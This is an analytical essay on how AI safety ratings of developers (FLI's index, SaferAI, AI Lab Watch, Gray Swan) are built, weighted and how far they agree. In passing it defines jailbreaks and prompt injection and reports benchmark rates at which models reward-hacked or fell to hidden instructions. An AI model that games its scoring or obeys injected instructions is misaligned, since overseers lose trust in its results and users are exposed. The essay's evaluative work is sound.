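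For the first area, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included 108 questions about laboratory protocols, with answers from 19 people with PhDs as a baseline. xAI reported Grok 4.1's results on tests of biological and chemical knowledge but did not assign the model a risk level. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the sheet has "Not Mentioned" in all five areas.

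This evidence clearly separates the top companies from the bottom ones, but it is harder to use for companies that are close together. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, yet the sheet lists manipulation tests for Anthropic and Google DeepMind and none for OpenAI. It lists none for Meta either, but FLI's summary of the domain mentions the omission for Meta and not for OpenAI.

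Another indicator is *human uplift trials*, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without help from a model. None of the nine companies reported one for the model that FLI assessed. Anthropic had run trials with the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts tried to work out how to reconstruct a virus. Panoplia Laboratories, an outside organisation, had tested novices in a real laboratory with models including Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

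A year earlier, Anthropic's trials had helped it lead this domain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) credited the company with the only trials of biological risk that used human participants. A trial of an older model can't show what a stronger one makes possible, so it is reasonable for FLI to ask about the latest model. But a company that ran a trial on its previous model knows more about the danger than one that has never run a trial. The 2026 sheet mentions the older trials, and each reviewer had to decide whether to give any credit for them.

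*Bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for finding faults, are easier to compare. FLI is mainly interested in faults in how a model behaves, such as *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The sheet describes five programmes:

| Company | Top reward | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $35,000 | Jailbreaks on harmful biology, and security faults |
| OpenAI | $25,000 | Jailbreaks on biological risks, from April to June 2026 |
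| Google DeepMind | $20,000 | Security and abuse problems in Google's AI products |
| Meta | $30,000 | Privacy and security faults, such as extracting training data |
| xAI | $20,000 | Conventional security faults only |

FLI found no public programme at the other four companies. The size of the reward is a poor way to compare programmes, since Meta offers more than Google but for a narrower set of faults. The entry for Meta also seems inconsistent with FLI's summary of the company's progress, where FLI praises it for bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors".

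No company reported paying independent experts to check its safety evaluations and its interpretation of them. Two of the six indicators, independent review and uplift trials, therefore did little to separate the companies, though they could still lower everyone's grade. Independent review may become a more useful indicator because an Illinois law will require large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028.

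FLI gives the reviewers a grading scale for each domain. In Risk Assessment, a C means partial assessments, uneven quality, little external input and serious harms that are "mostly controlled". A D means fragmented assessments, no external review and poorly controlled harms. These descriptions combine how well a company looks for danger with how well it prevents harm. No grade would fit a company that tested thoroughly but did little about the problems it found, so reviewers would have to decide whether testing or prevention mattered more.

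### The Summer 2026 results

Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The overall score in FLI's table is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
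| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

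Averaging a company's letter grades doesn't reproduce its published score. Anthropic's six grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. Every other company's average is also below its published score. The averages put Alibaba Cloud (0.68) ahead of Z.ai (0.57), the reverse of the published order.

FLI probably calculates the scores from unrounded averages and then rounds down to get the letters. All the overall grades in the Summer 2026 and Winter 2025 tables fit this rule. An F in a domain can therefore stand for any average below 0.7, the value of a D-.

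Rounding down makes the results look worse. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). If FLI rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D each, and xAI and DeepSeek a D- each. Mistral would be the only company with an F. The rounding doesn't affect the order of the companies, but two of FLI's headline findings depend on it, that no company scored above C+ and that one company failed in each of the United States, China and Europe.

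In their comments on Existential Safety, the reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". Those companies scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. A company can therefore get a D+ in this domain without an explicit strategy.

A different problem in the Current Harms domain is that reviewers may have treated companies inconsistently. FLI added an indicator for military use in this edition, and six of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral) had sought defence work. Yet reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, citing "questionable military engagements". Anthropic still got the highest grade in the domain, but if some reviewers marked it down for something they overlooked at other companies, its lead is smaller than it should be.

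### How the index has changed

In the first edition of FLI's AI Safety Index, in November 2024, seven experts assessed six companies in six domains. The Winter 2025 edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators. The Summer 2026 edition added Mistral to the companies, Robert Trager to the reviewers, and indicators on military use and major safety incidents to the Current Harms domain.

The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 table makes it possible to compare the last two editions:

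| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Change | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | 1st to 1st |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | 2nd to 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | 3rd to 3rd |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 6th to 4th |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | 5th to 5th |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | 8th to 6th |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 4th to 7th |
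| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | 7th to 8th |

Alibaba Cloud rose from last place to sixth even though its score fell, because xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell further. In Winter 2025 the companies ranked fourth to eighth were within 0.19 points of each other, so small changes could reorder them. OpenAI's letter grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, while Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much and its letter grade stayed the same.

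Seven of the eight companies scored lower than before. The two new indicators probably don't explain the decline, although both concern things that could count against a company. They affected only the Current Harms domain, where grades rose for four companies and fell for two. In Risk Assessment, which had the same six indicators as before, grades fell for six companies and rose only for Meta.

Companies may have tested their newest models less thoroughly or published less about the tests. The absence of uplift trials fits this explanation, at least for Anthropic. The reviewers may also have become stricter, or the new reviewer may have been stricter than the others. Since FLI keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall was due to changes at the companies and how much to changes in the panel.

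Anthropic's grade for its safety framework also rose, from C+ to B-, while reviewers were criticising the company for weakening it. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause development unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. One reviewer thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But reviewers also found Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine, with clear definitions, outside reviews and an officer responsible for it. A single grade for the domain can't show that a framework became both more detailed and less binding.

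### Limitations that FLI acknowledges

FLI acknowledges several weaknesses. The most basic is that companies control what they disclose, so reviewers often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that is merely secretive.

FLI designed its indicators around this problem by focusing on areas where it could find meaningful differences between companies. It left out spending on the security of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, because companies rarely disclose it. Choosing indicators that separate companies suits a ranking but can distort an absolute grade. If all nine companies protected their weights badly and disclosed nothing about it, the problem would not lower any of their scores.

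The Current Harms domain has a similar gap. FLI thinks it probably understates the extent of harm because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents. It doesn't properly cover damage that is hard to measure or attribute to one company, such as the effects of chatbots on education. FLI recommends treating benchmark results as a floor.

FLI also worries that it undervalues safety culture by focusing on practices it can document. GAO had the same worry about the NRC, and FLI has much less evidence of safety culture to use, mainly public records of how companies have treated employees who raised concerns.

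Another limitation is that FLI stopped collecting evidence in June. The safety company Gray Swan's first comparison of AI models, published later in 2026, covered Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both successors to the models that FLI's reviewers had assessed.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI rates companies mainly on their safety frameworks, a much narrower task than FLI's. Its first ratings, published in October 2024, used a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic came first of six companies with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate", and xAI came last with 0. According to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos said xAI scored 0 because the company had published barely anything about risk management.

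By July 2025, SaferAI was scoring companies in percentages, using 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that 0% means a company's framework doesn't mention the principle, and 100% means the company has carried out the measures in an exemplary way. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI considered all of them "weak" or worse. Because SaferAI was mostly scoring documents, these percentages are better evidence of what companies had promised than of what they did.

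Unlike the Future of Life Institute (FLI), SaferAI gives each criterion a fixed weight. FLI's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of the evidence for its Summer 2025 index, shows how SaferAI's scores add up. Anthropic got 50% for covering risks that researchers have already described and 10% for justifying the ones it left out. The two criteria count equally, so Anthropic got 30% for known risks. It got 0% for looking for unknown risks.

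Anthropic scored 28% for risk identification. It earned 12 of the 60 points available for known risks (40) and unknown risks (20), so it must have earned 16 of the 40 points available for the other criteria. Risk identification makes up a quarter of the overall score, so it added 7 percentage points to Anthropic's final rating.

Meta scored lower than Anthropic on known risks, with 13%, and also got 0% for unknown risks. Its total for risk identification was still higher than Anthropic's, at 33%, so it must have scored about 70% on the remaining criteria. Fixed weights let outsiders trace a result like this to its source, which they can't do with FLI's method. Scoring still requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether a company's coverage of known risks deserves 50% or 25%.

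Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all from SaferAI, applied the 65 criteria to the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They adapted the criteria from risk management in other high-risk industries and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks and governing the process. They wanted to find out what the frameworks commit companies to, because new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account.

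SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to FLI. FLI's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four groups as its indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although FLI's reviewers do their own grading. The two schemes therefore aren't fully independent, so agreement between them about a company's framework is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated sources would be.

### AI Lab Watch and schemes that score something else

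AI Lab Watch no longer appears to be active. When FLI published its index in July 2026, Stein-Perlman had last updated the site on 15 September 2025. He had last updated his related site, AISafetyClaims.org, which tracked companies' claims about the safety of their models, on 1 September 2025. FLI still used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' technical safety research for its Existential Safety domain, but had to add newer research and companies the site had never covered.

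The Foundation Model Transparency Index is easier to defend because its aim is more modest. It scores each company out of 100 for what the company makes public about its main model. The score covers 15 areas, grouped into what went into the model (such as data and computing power), the model's own characteristics, and how people use it after release. A company can therefore score highly by openly describing a dangerous model.

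According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. DeepSeek and Meta scored poorly despite making their models' weights available to everyone.

The fall from 58 to 40 does not show that companies became more secretive by 18 points, because in 2025 the researchers introduced new indicators and assessed several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. If ten companies averaged 58 one year and three newcomers with 14 points each joined them the next, the average would fall to about 48 even if the original ten disclosed as much as before. Comparing only the companies in both editions, on the indicators common to both, would give a better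 estimate of the change.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker scores models' behaviour rather than companies' practices. It uses 17 benchmarks, including one for *reward hacking*, where a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were best at resisting *prompt injection*, where attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded against them about 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the most vulnerable model, made by Nvidia.

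These results are hard to turn into a ranking of companies, since Google could come near the top or the bottom depending on the model and the test. They have an advantage over FLI's evidence because the tester observes the behaviour directly and doesn't need the developer's account. Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations independently. It is also developing benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests, although Nvidia's poor result suggests that it received little leniency.

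### Why the makers publish scores

FLI and SaferAI both think that competition alone won't make AI developers safe enough. FLI grades companies on their tests for dangerous capabilities because, it argues, market forces often deal with routine risks but extreme ones require deliberate foresight. A customer who gets bad answers from a chatbot can switch to another, but can't easily find out whether the developer checked if the model could help someone make a weapon. A developer that skips this check can also release its model sooner.

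The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that developers both design their safety tests and decide what to publish about them. This gives them an incentive to choose lenient tests or play down alarming results, while regulators, investors and the public have to rely on what the developers report. FLI compares companies' practices in the hope of making careful companies look better than careless ones. Its page for the Winter 2025 edition of its index calls this a "race to the top" on safety. FLI also publishes recommendations for each company, which it says could improve future scores with relatively modest effort.

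SaferAI aims to improve risk management and make AI companies more accountable, according to a statement quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* Campos says the ratings fill a gap until governments do their own assessments. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, also hopes for a race to the top.

The clearest success so far is that companies have revealed things they had not published before. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, FLI's announcement of the Winter 2025 results, Cumming (2025) called it a win for transparency that five companies had answered the survey. Five companies also answered in Summer 2026, although xAI did not, and some of their answers were unflattering. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff had been using it widely inside the company. Z.ai admitted that it had not commissioned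 any outside testing before release.

There is less evidence that the scores have made companies safer. Meta published a more detailed framework and moved up the ranking, as the index's makers would hope. But Axios reported that the reviewers found Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The companies might have retreated further without public scores, or the scores might have made no difference. The law may also have done more than the index to improve the frameworks, since FLI itself notes that companies were updating them as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union.

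## How far the order depends on weights and on who does the rating

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) weights the six domains of its AI Safety Index equally in the composite score, but someone else could reasonably give some domains more weight than others. On the published Summer 2026 grades, no choice of weights would reverse the order of the top three companies or lift Mistral above any of its rivals, but the five companies in between can change places. A different rater can also produce a different order. In July 2025, three rating schemes all put Anthropic first but differed on every other place.

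### What the weights decide

With equal weights, each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. If Google DeepMind raised its Information Sharing grade from a B- (2.7) to a B+ (3.3), its overall score would rise by 0.6/6, or 0.1. It would gain the same 0.1 by raising its Existential Safety average by 0.6. In FLI's formula, a point gained by telling the public more about today's models therefore counts as much as a point gained by preparing better to control future ones.

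Whether that exchange is fair depends partly on facts. Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control within a few years has a reason to give Existential Safety more weight. But two people could agree on the probability of every harm and still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of human extinction against the harm that chatbots do now. Better evidence about the companies would not settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

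Equal domain weights are a judgement too, because they depend on how FLI divided up the subject. Governance and Information Sharing together make up a third of the score, but they would make up a fifth if FLI had combined them into one domain. An indicator's weight also depends on how many others are in its domain. If reviewers counted every indicator within a domain equally, each of the four in Existential Safety would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing 1/60.

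A domain also has little effect on the order if most companies' grades in it are similar. In Summer 2026, Existential Safety grades ran from F (0) to D+ (1.3), so the domain could separate two companies by at most 1.3/6, or 0.22 points. Governance grades ran from F to B (3.0) and could separate them by up to 0.5. Judging by the published letter grades, Existential Safety affects the order least, although FLI says it highlights existential risk because planning ahead for it has become urgent. The domain has no effect on the order of the bottom six companies, which all got an F.

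An assessor who didn't want good grades to offset bad ones could score each company by its worst domain. Anthropic and OpenAI would then tie on 1.3, Google DeepMind would get 1.0, and the other six would tie on zero. That rule suits someone who thinks one serious gap is enough to cause a disaster, but it leaves out most of what the reviewers found.

### Reweighting the Summer 2026 index

The table converts the published letter grades to points and combines them in three ways. When Current Harms counts for half, the other five domains each count for a tenth.

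| Company | Published score | Letters, equal weights | Current Harms counts for half | Current Harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.61 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
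| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Changing the domain weights cannot reverse the order of the top three. Anthropic matches or beats every other company in all six domains, OpenAI matches or beats Google DeepMind in all six, and Google DeepMind beats each of the remaining companies in every domain. Some weights would produce ties. Anthropic and OpenAI would tie if only Risk Assessment and Existential Safety counted, because they have the same letter grades in both. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would tie if only Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Information Sharing counted.

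This result holds for the letter grades, which hide small differences. FLI reports that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, although Anthropic also has a C+ there, so enough weight on that domain would put OpenAI first. If FLI rounds averages down to get its letters, Risk Assessment would need more than 57% of the weight, with the other five domains sharing the rest equally. A C+ would then cover averages from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI's lead would be smaller than 0.4. Anthropic is 0.38 ahead overall, or 2.28 points across six domains. Even if OpenAI were 0.4 ahead in Risk Assessment, Anthropic would be ahead by a total of 2.68 in the other five, an average of 0.54 each. In the Winter 2025 edition, FLI gave Anthropic the best score in every domain, so no weights could have put another company above it.

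Given the published letter grades, changing the weights can reverse the order of only five of the 36 possible pairs among the nine companies. These are Meta paired with Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and xAI paired with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. In each pair, one company has the higher grade in Current Harms and the other has the higher grade in at least one other domain.

Meta would lose fourth place to Alibaba Cloud if Current Harms had about 39% of the weight, and Z.ai would also overtake it at about 44%. On that domain alone, Meta would be joint sixth with DeepSeek. FLI gives Current Harms only 17%, but a parent might choose the higher weights, given that one reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues". Leaving the domain out would lift xAI from seventh to fifth. Reviewers failed xAI on Current Harms partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual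 images of minors.

Ranking by letter grades puts Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai, the reverse of the published order, because rounding lowered Z.ai's total more. Z.ai's published score implies a total of about 5.3 points across the six domains, but its letter grades add up to only 3.4. Alibaba Cloud's published score implies 5.2 points, and its letter grades add up to 4.1. The two developers' grades differ only in Governance, where Alibaba Cloud's is higher, so no set of weights could put Z.ai ahead on letter grades.

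### Disagreement that the grades conceal

Reweighting can't show whether the grades are right, or how far the reviewers agreed on them. FLI says that reviewers disagreed about Governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. FLI doesn't say how far apart their grades were, and individual grades are confidential.

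Suppose that five reviewers grade each domain, and that their grades for the same company have a standard deviation of 0.7, or about two steps on FLI's scale. If their disagreements are independent across domains and companies, the gap between two overall scores has a standard error of about 0.18. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind would then be 1.5 standard errors, and a gap that size could easily come from the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would be about two standard errors.

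If the same five people graded every domain, and a reviewer who favoured a company did so throughout, the standard error would rise to about 0.44 and neither lead would be convincing. A reviewer who was equally harsh on every company would not change the order, because the harshness would cancel out when comparing companies.

Averaging scores from more reviewers would reduce these errors, but it wouldn't correct mistakes in the grading sheets that all the reviewers work from. If a sheet leaves out a test that a company ran, or repeats a company's exaggerated account of one, everyone who relies on the sheet makes the same mistake, so their scores could all be wrong even if they agree perfectly.

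SaferAI's judgements are easier to challenge because readers can check any score against the company's own words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Readers still can't see how much the researchers disagreed at first.

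### Three schemes in July 2025

FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch (Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard) published results within a few days of each other in July 2025. Five companies appear in all three sets of results, which are FLI's for Summer 2025, SaferAI's ratings and the scorecard dated 13 July (AI Lab Watch, 2025). The places in the table are rankings among those five companies.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
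|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (2.64) | 1st (35%) | 1st (27%) |
| OpenAI | 2nd (2.10) | 2nd (33%) | 3rd (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd (1.76) | 4th (20%) | 2nd (21%) |
| Meta | 5th (1.06) | 3rd (22%) | 4th (5%) |
| xAI | 4th (1.23) | 5th (18%) | 5th (3%) |

Any two of the three schemes agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs of companies, but two random orders of five companies would agree on at least eight pairs about 12% of the time. All three schemes rank Anthropic first, which is a little more striking, since three random orders would have the same company at the top only 1 time in 25.

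Weights alone explain why AI Lab Watch put Meta above xAI. The two companies had identical scores in five of its seven categories. Meta scored 28% for boosting safety research and xAI scored zero, and these scores were reversed for sharing information about risks. Stein-Perlman gave research 14% of the total weight and information sharing 8%. The companies would have tied if these two weights had been equal, and xAI would have ranked higher if they had been swapped.

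He weighted each category by its importance for safety and by how informative the evidence was, and called both the scores and the weights "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing.

AI Lab Watch also placed Google DeepMind above OpenAI, mainly because of higher scores for safety research (56% against 37%) and planning (26% against 0%). In Summer 2025, FLI's reviewers also favoured Google DeepMind slightly on Existential Safety, giving it a D- and OpenAI an F, but they graded OpenAI higher in four other domains. With those grades, Google DeepMind would have ranked ahead only if Existential Safety had carried at least about 41% of the weight. AI Lab Watch concentrated on extreme risks, and a reader who cared most about those risks might draw roughly the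 same order from FLI's table.

SaferAI's choice of what to assess helps explain why it put Meta above Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues say Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments to model risks and to monitor released systems, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two schemes also gave credit for research and published tests. Google DeepMind complained at the time that SaferAI hadn't counted all its safety work.

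Semafor reported that Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in SaferAI's October 2024 ratings, and that SaferAI later repeated "the same analysis". But according to Stelling and colleagues, the 2024 ratings drew on all of a company's public documents, including research papers, while the later ones used only its framework. Meta may have overtaken Google DeepMind in the later ratings partly because it wrote a better framework and partly because SaferAI stopped counting things that Google DeepMind did more of.

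The order depends on the weights here too. In their full results for 12 companies, Stelling and colleagues weighted four groups of criteria equally and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Google DeepMind was 7 percentage points ahead on risk treatment (the measures that keep risks under control) and behind on the other three. If risk treatment had counted for a third of the score instead of a quarter, the two would have swapped places. Anthropic's lead of one percentage point over OpenAI also depended on the weights. OpenAI did better at identifying and analysing risks, and would have come first if governance had counted for less than about 19% of the score.

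A rater's other work can complicate a ranking. In the same results, the Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework. A company advised by the people who wrote the criteria will probably produce a document that meets more of them, even if they don't rate it leniently. The score is therefore weaker evidence that G42 manages risk better than its rivals.

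### Why agreement between the schemes proves less than it seems to

When SaferAI released its July 2025 ratings, FLI told its newsletter readers that the results were similar to those of its own index, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. The newsletter didn't mention that SaferAI had also done the analysis for Safety Frameworks, one of the index's six domains. The 2026 edition of the index still drew on evidence from both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, although FLI's reviewers did all the scoring.

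Leaving both domains out of FLI's Summer 2025 letter grades gives Anthropic 3.10, OpenAI 2.43, Google DeepMind 2.00, xAI 1.33 and Meta 1.00. This is the order FLI published, so the overlap doesn't produce it by itself. But the schemes also use many of the same company documents. If a company described its testing as more thorough than it was, both FLI and AI Lab Watch could give it too much credit, and their agreement would make the mistake look well supported.

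The case for ranking Anthropic first is stronger than if only one scheme had ranked it first, but much weaker than if three groups had reached that conclusion from separate evidence. The schemes' disagreements show which positions in the ranking depend on what the rater chose to assess.

### How much hospital ratings disagree

Hospital ratings are a useful comparison because raters have far more hospitals to assess and can use records of patient outcomes. In *National hospital ratings systems share few common scores*, Austin, Jha and colleagues (2015) compared four American systems: U.S. News & World Report's Best Hospitals, Healthgrades' 100 best hospitals, the Leapfrog Group's Hospital Safety Score and Consumer Reports' safety score. They used ratings from mid-2012 to mid-2013 to label hospitals as high or low performers under each system, then checked how far the labels overlapped.

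No hospital was a high performer in all four rating systems. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one system rated as high performers, only 10% were also high performers in another, according to the American Hospital Association (2015). Three of the systems also identified poor performers. NEJM Journal Watch reports that no hospital was a low performer in all three, and only 15 were low performers in two.

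The 10% figure probably exaggerates how much the raters disagreed about quality, because their lists differed in length. If one system names 100 top hospitals and another gives its best grade to 700, only 14% of the hospitals on either list will be on both, even if the longer list includes all 100. A correlation between the underlying scores would measure agreement better, but it can't be calculated from Healthgrades' list of winners.

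The systems also had different aims. Austin told The Hospitalist that U.S. News looked for the best centres for the most complicated cases, while Leapfrog concentrated on how well hospitals avoided harms such as errors and infections. A hospital could be excellent at rare operations and still have too many infections. Austin and colleagues thought that differences in focus and measures largely explained why the ratings disagreed, but that most users probably didn't know about these differences.

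That explanation also applies to the AI schemes. A company described in a headline as the second-safest may have been ranked on its written promises, its preparation for extreme risks, or a mixture of criteria that includes privacy and military work. The low rate of overlap doesn't carry over, because each scheme scores most of the handful of leading AI developers, and with five companies some agreement is almost inevitable.

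### What ratings of corporate responsibility disagree about

Investors use ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Like AI safety raters, ESG raters have to combine policies, outcomes and judgements about very different topics. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) examined why six prominent ESG agencies, including MSCI, S&P Global and Sustainalytics, give the same company different scores.

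They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into a common set of categories, so that they could compare what each agency thought of a company on the same topic. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope** is disagreement about which topics to include. One agency might count lobbying and another might ignore it.
- **Measurement** is disagreement about how a company is doing on the same topic. One agency might judge workplace safety by injury rates and another by whether the company has a safety policy.
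- **Weights** are disagreement about how much each topic matters.

Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the divergence to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weights. If two agencies scored a company 70 and 50 out of 100 and the gap split in those proportions, about 11 of the 20 points would come from measurement, 8 from scope and 1 from weights.

These percentages measure the sources of disagreement between the agencies, not how far any agency was from the truth. There is no reason to expect the same proportions for AI developers. SaferAI's scope is much narrower than FLI's, so scope could easily matter more. The top of FLI's ranking survives reweighting, but this is limited reassurance because weights were the smallest source of disagreement in the ESG case.

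Ratings of the companies' safety frameworks may show disagreement about measurement. FLI's Summer 2026 reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-, while Stelling and colleagues had put Meta slightly ahead, although both used SaferAI's four groups of criteria. The raters may have judged similar commitments differently, but the companies had updated their frameworks in between, so the reversal could reflect real changes.

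Berg and colleagues also found a *rater effect*, in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in specific categories. A similar effect could help explain why so few pairs in FLI's table change places under different weights. If a reviewer who admires Anthropic's research also gives it the benefit of the doubt on governance and privacy, Anthropic will lead in more domains than it should. The same pattern would appear if companies that were careful in one domain were careful in all of them. Readers can't distinguish between these explanations using the published averages.

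Making every rater use the same method would reduce disagreement. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings because it would fix an imperfect measure in place, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. They also think the existing ratings contain some real information despite the noise. For AI developers, a common method would remove the differences in scope between FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, but the raters could then all make the same mistakes.

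Credit raters can test their ratings by checking which borrowers repaid their debts. Berg (2025), in a short summary of the ESG research, argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome of this kind. FLI's index has the same problem, since its six domains range from user privacy to human extinction, and no single event could show that its order was correct.

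## Whether AI safety scores measure safety or disclosure

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) concedes that a low score on its AI Safety Index may mean that a company is careless or only that it is secretive. FLI also can't verify the claims that companies do publish.

The more often developers publish the tests they run, the more strongly a lack of published results suggests that a developer ran none. Suppose half of all developers test their models for biological risks, 80% of those publish the results, and none reports a test it didn't run. A developer that has published nothing then has about a 17% chance of having tested. If only 30% of the developers that test publish, the chance rises to 41%. FLI found no mention of any dangerous capability tests by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. This is evidence that they ran none, but we can't tell how strong it is without knowing how often developers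 publish the tests they run.

### How many indicators reward disclosure

Going by FLI's definitions, about 17 of the 37 indicators in the Summer 2026 edition reward a company for publishing something, signing something or answering questions.

| Domain | Indicators | Reward disclosure | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 1 | Explaining how testers drew out a model's dangerous abilities |
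| Current Harms | 9 | 0 | – |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4 | The contents of a published framework |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 2 | A published strategy and published research |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | 1 | An accessible whistleblowing policy |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 9 | Everything except lobbying on safety laws |

Someone else could exclude the four framework indicators, because a company must publish a framework to earn credit on them, but its grade depends on what it commits to. That would reduce the count from 17 to 13. If reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally, the 17 would make up about 47% of the overall score, and the 13 about 30%.

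Removing the Information Sharing domain would not change how the nine companies rank by letter grade, but disclosure could still affect the ranking because most of the other domains also depend on it. For example, a company that runs a trial with human participants and keeps it secret gets no credit for it under Risk Assessment.

The Current Harms domain depends least on disclosure, because outsiders can run benchmarks and journalists can report incidents. Alibaba Cloud's C- in that domain is 0.3 points below Google DeepMind's C, while its F in Risk Assessment is 2.3 points below Google DeepMind's C+. Alibaba Cloud may do far less testing than Google DeepMind, or it may do some testing that it doesn't publish. Its models could also behave well in everyday use even if nobody at the company had checked whether they could help someone make a weapon.

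Signing safety commitments seems to earn little credit by itself. Mistral signed both the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, but got a D- for Information Sharing, the joint lowest grade. Meta declined to sign the European code and got a D+. Mistral has not published the safety framework promised in the Seoul commitments, so the reviewers had good reason to give its signature little weight.

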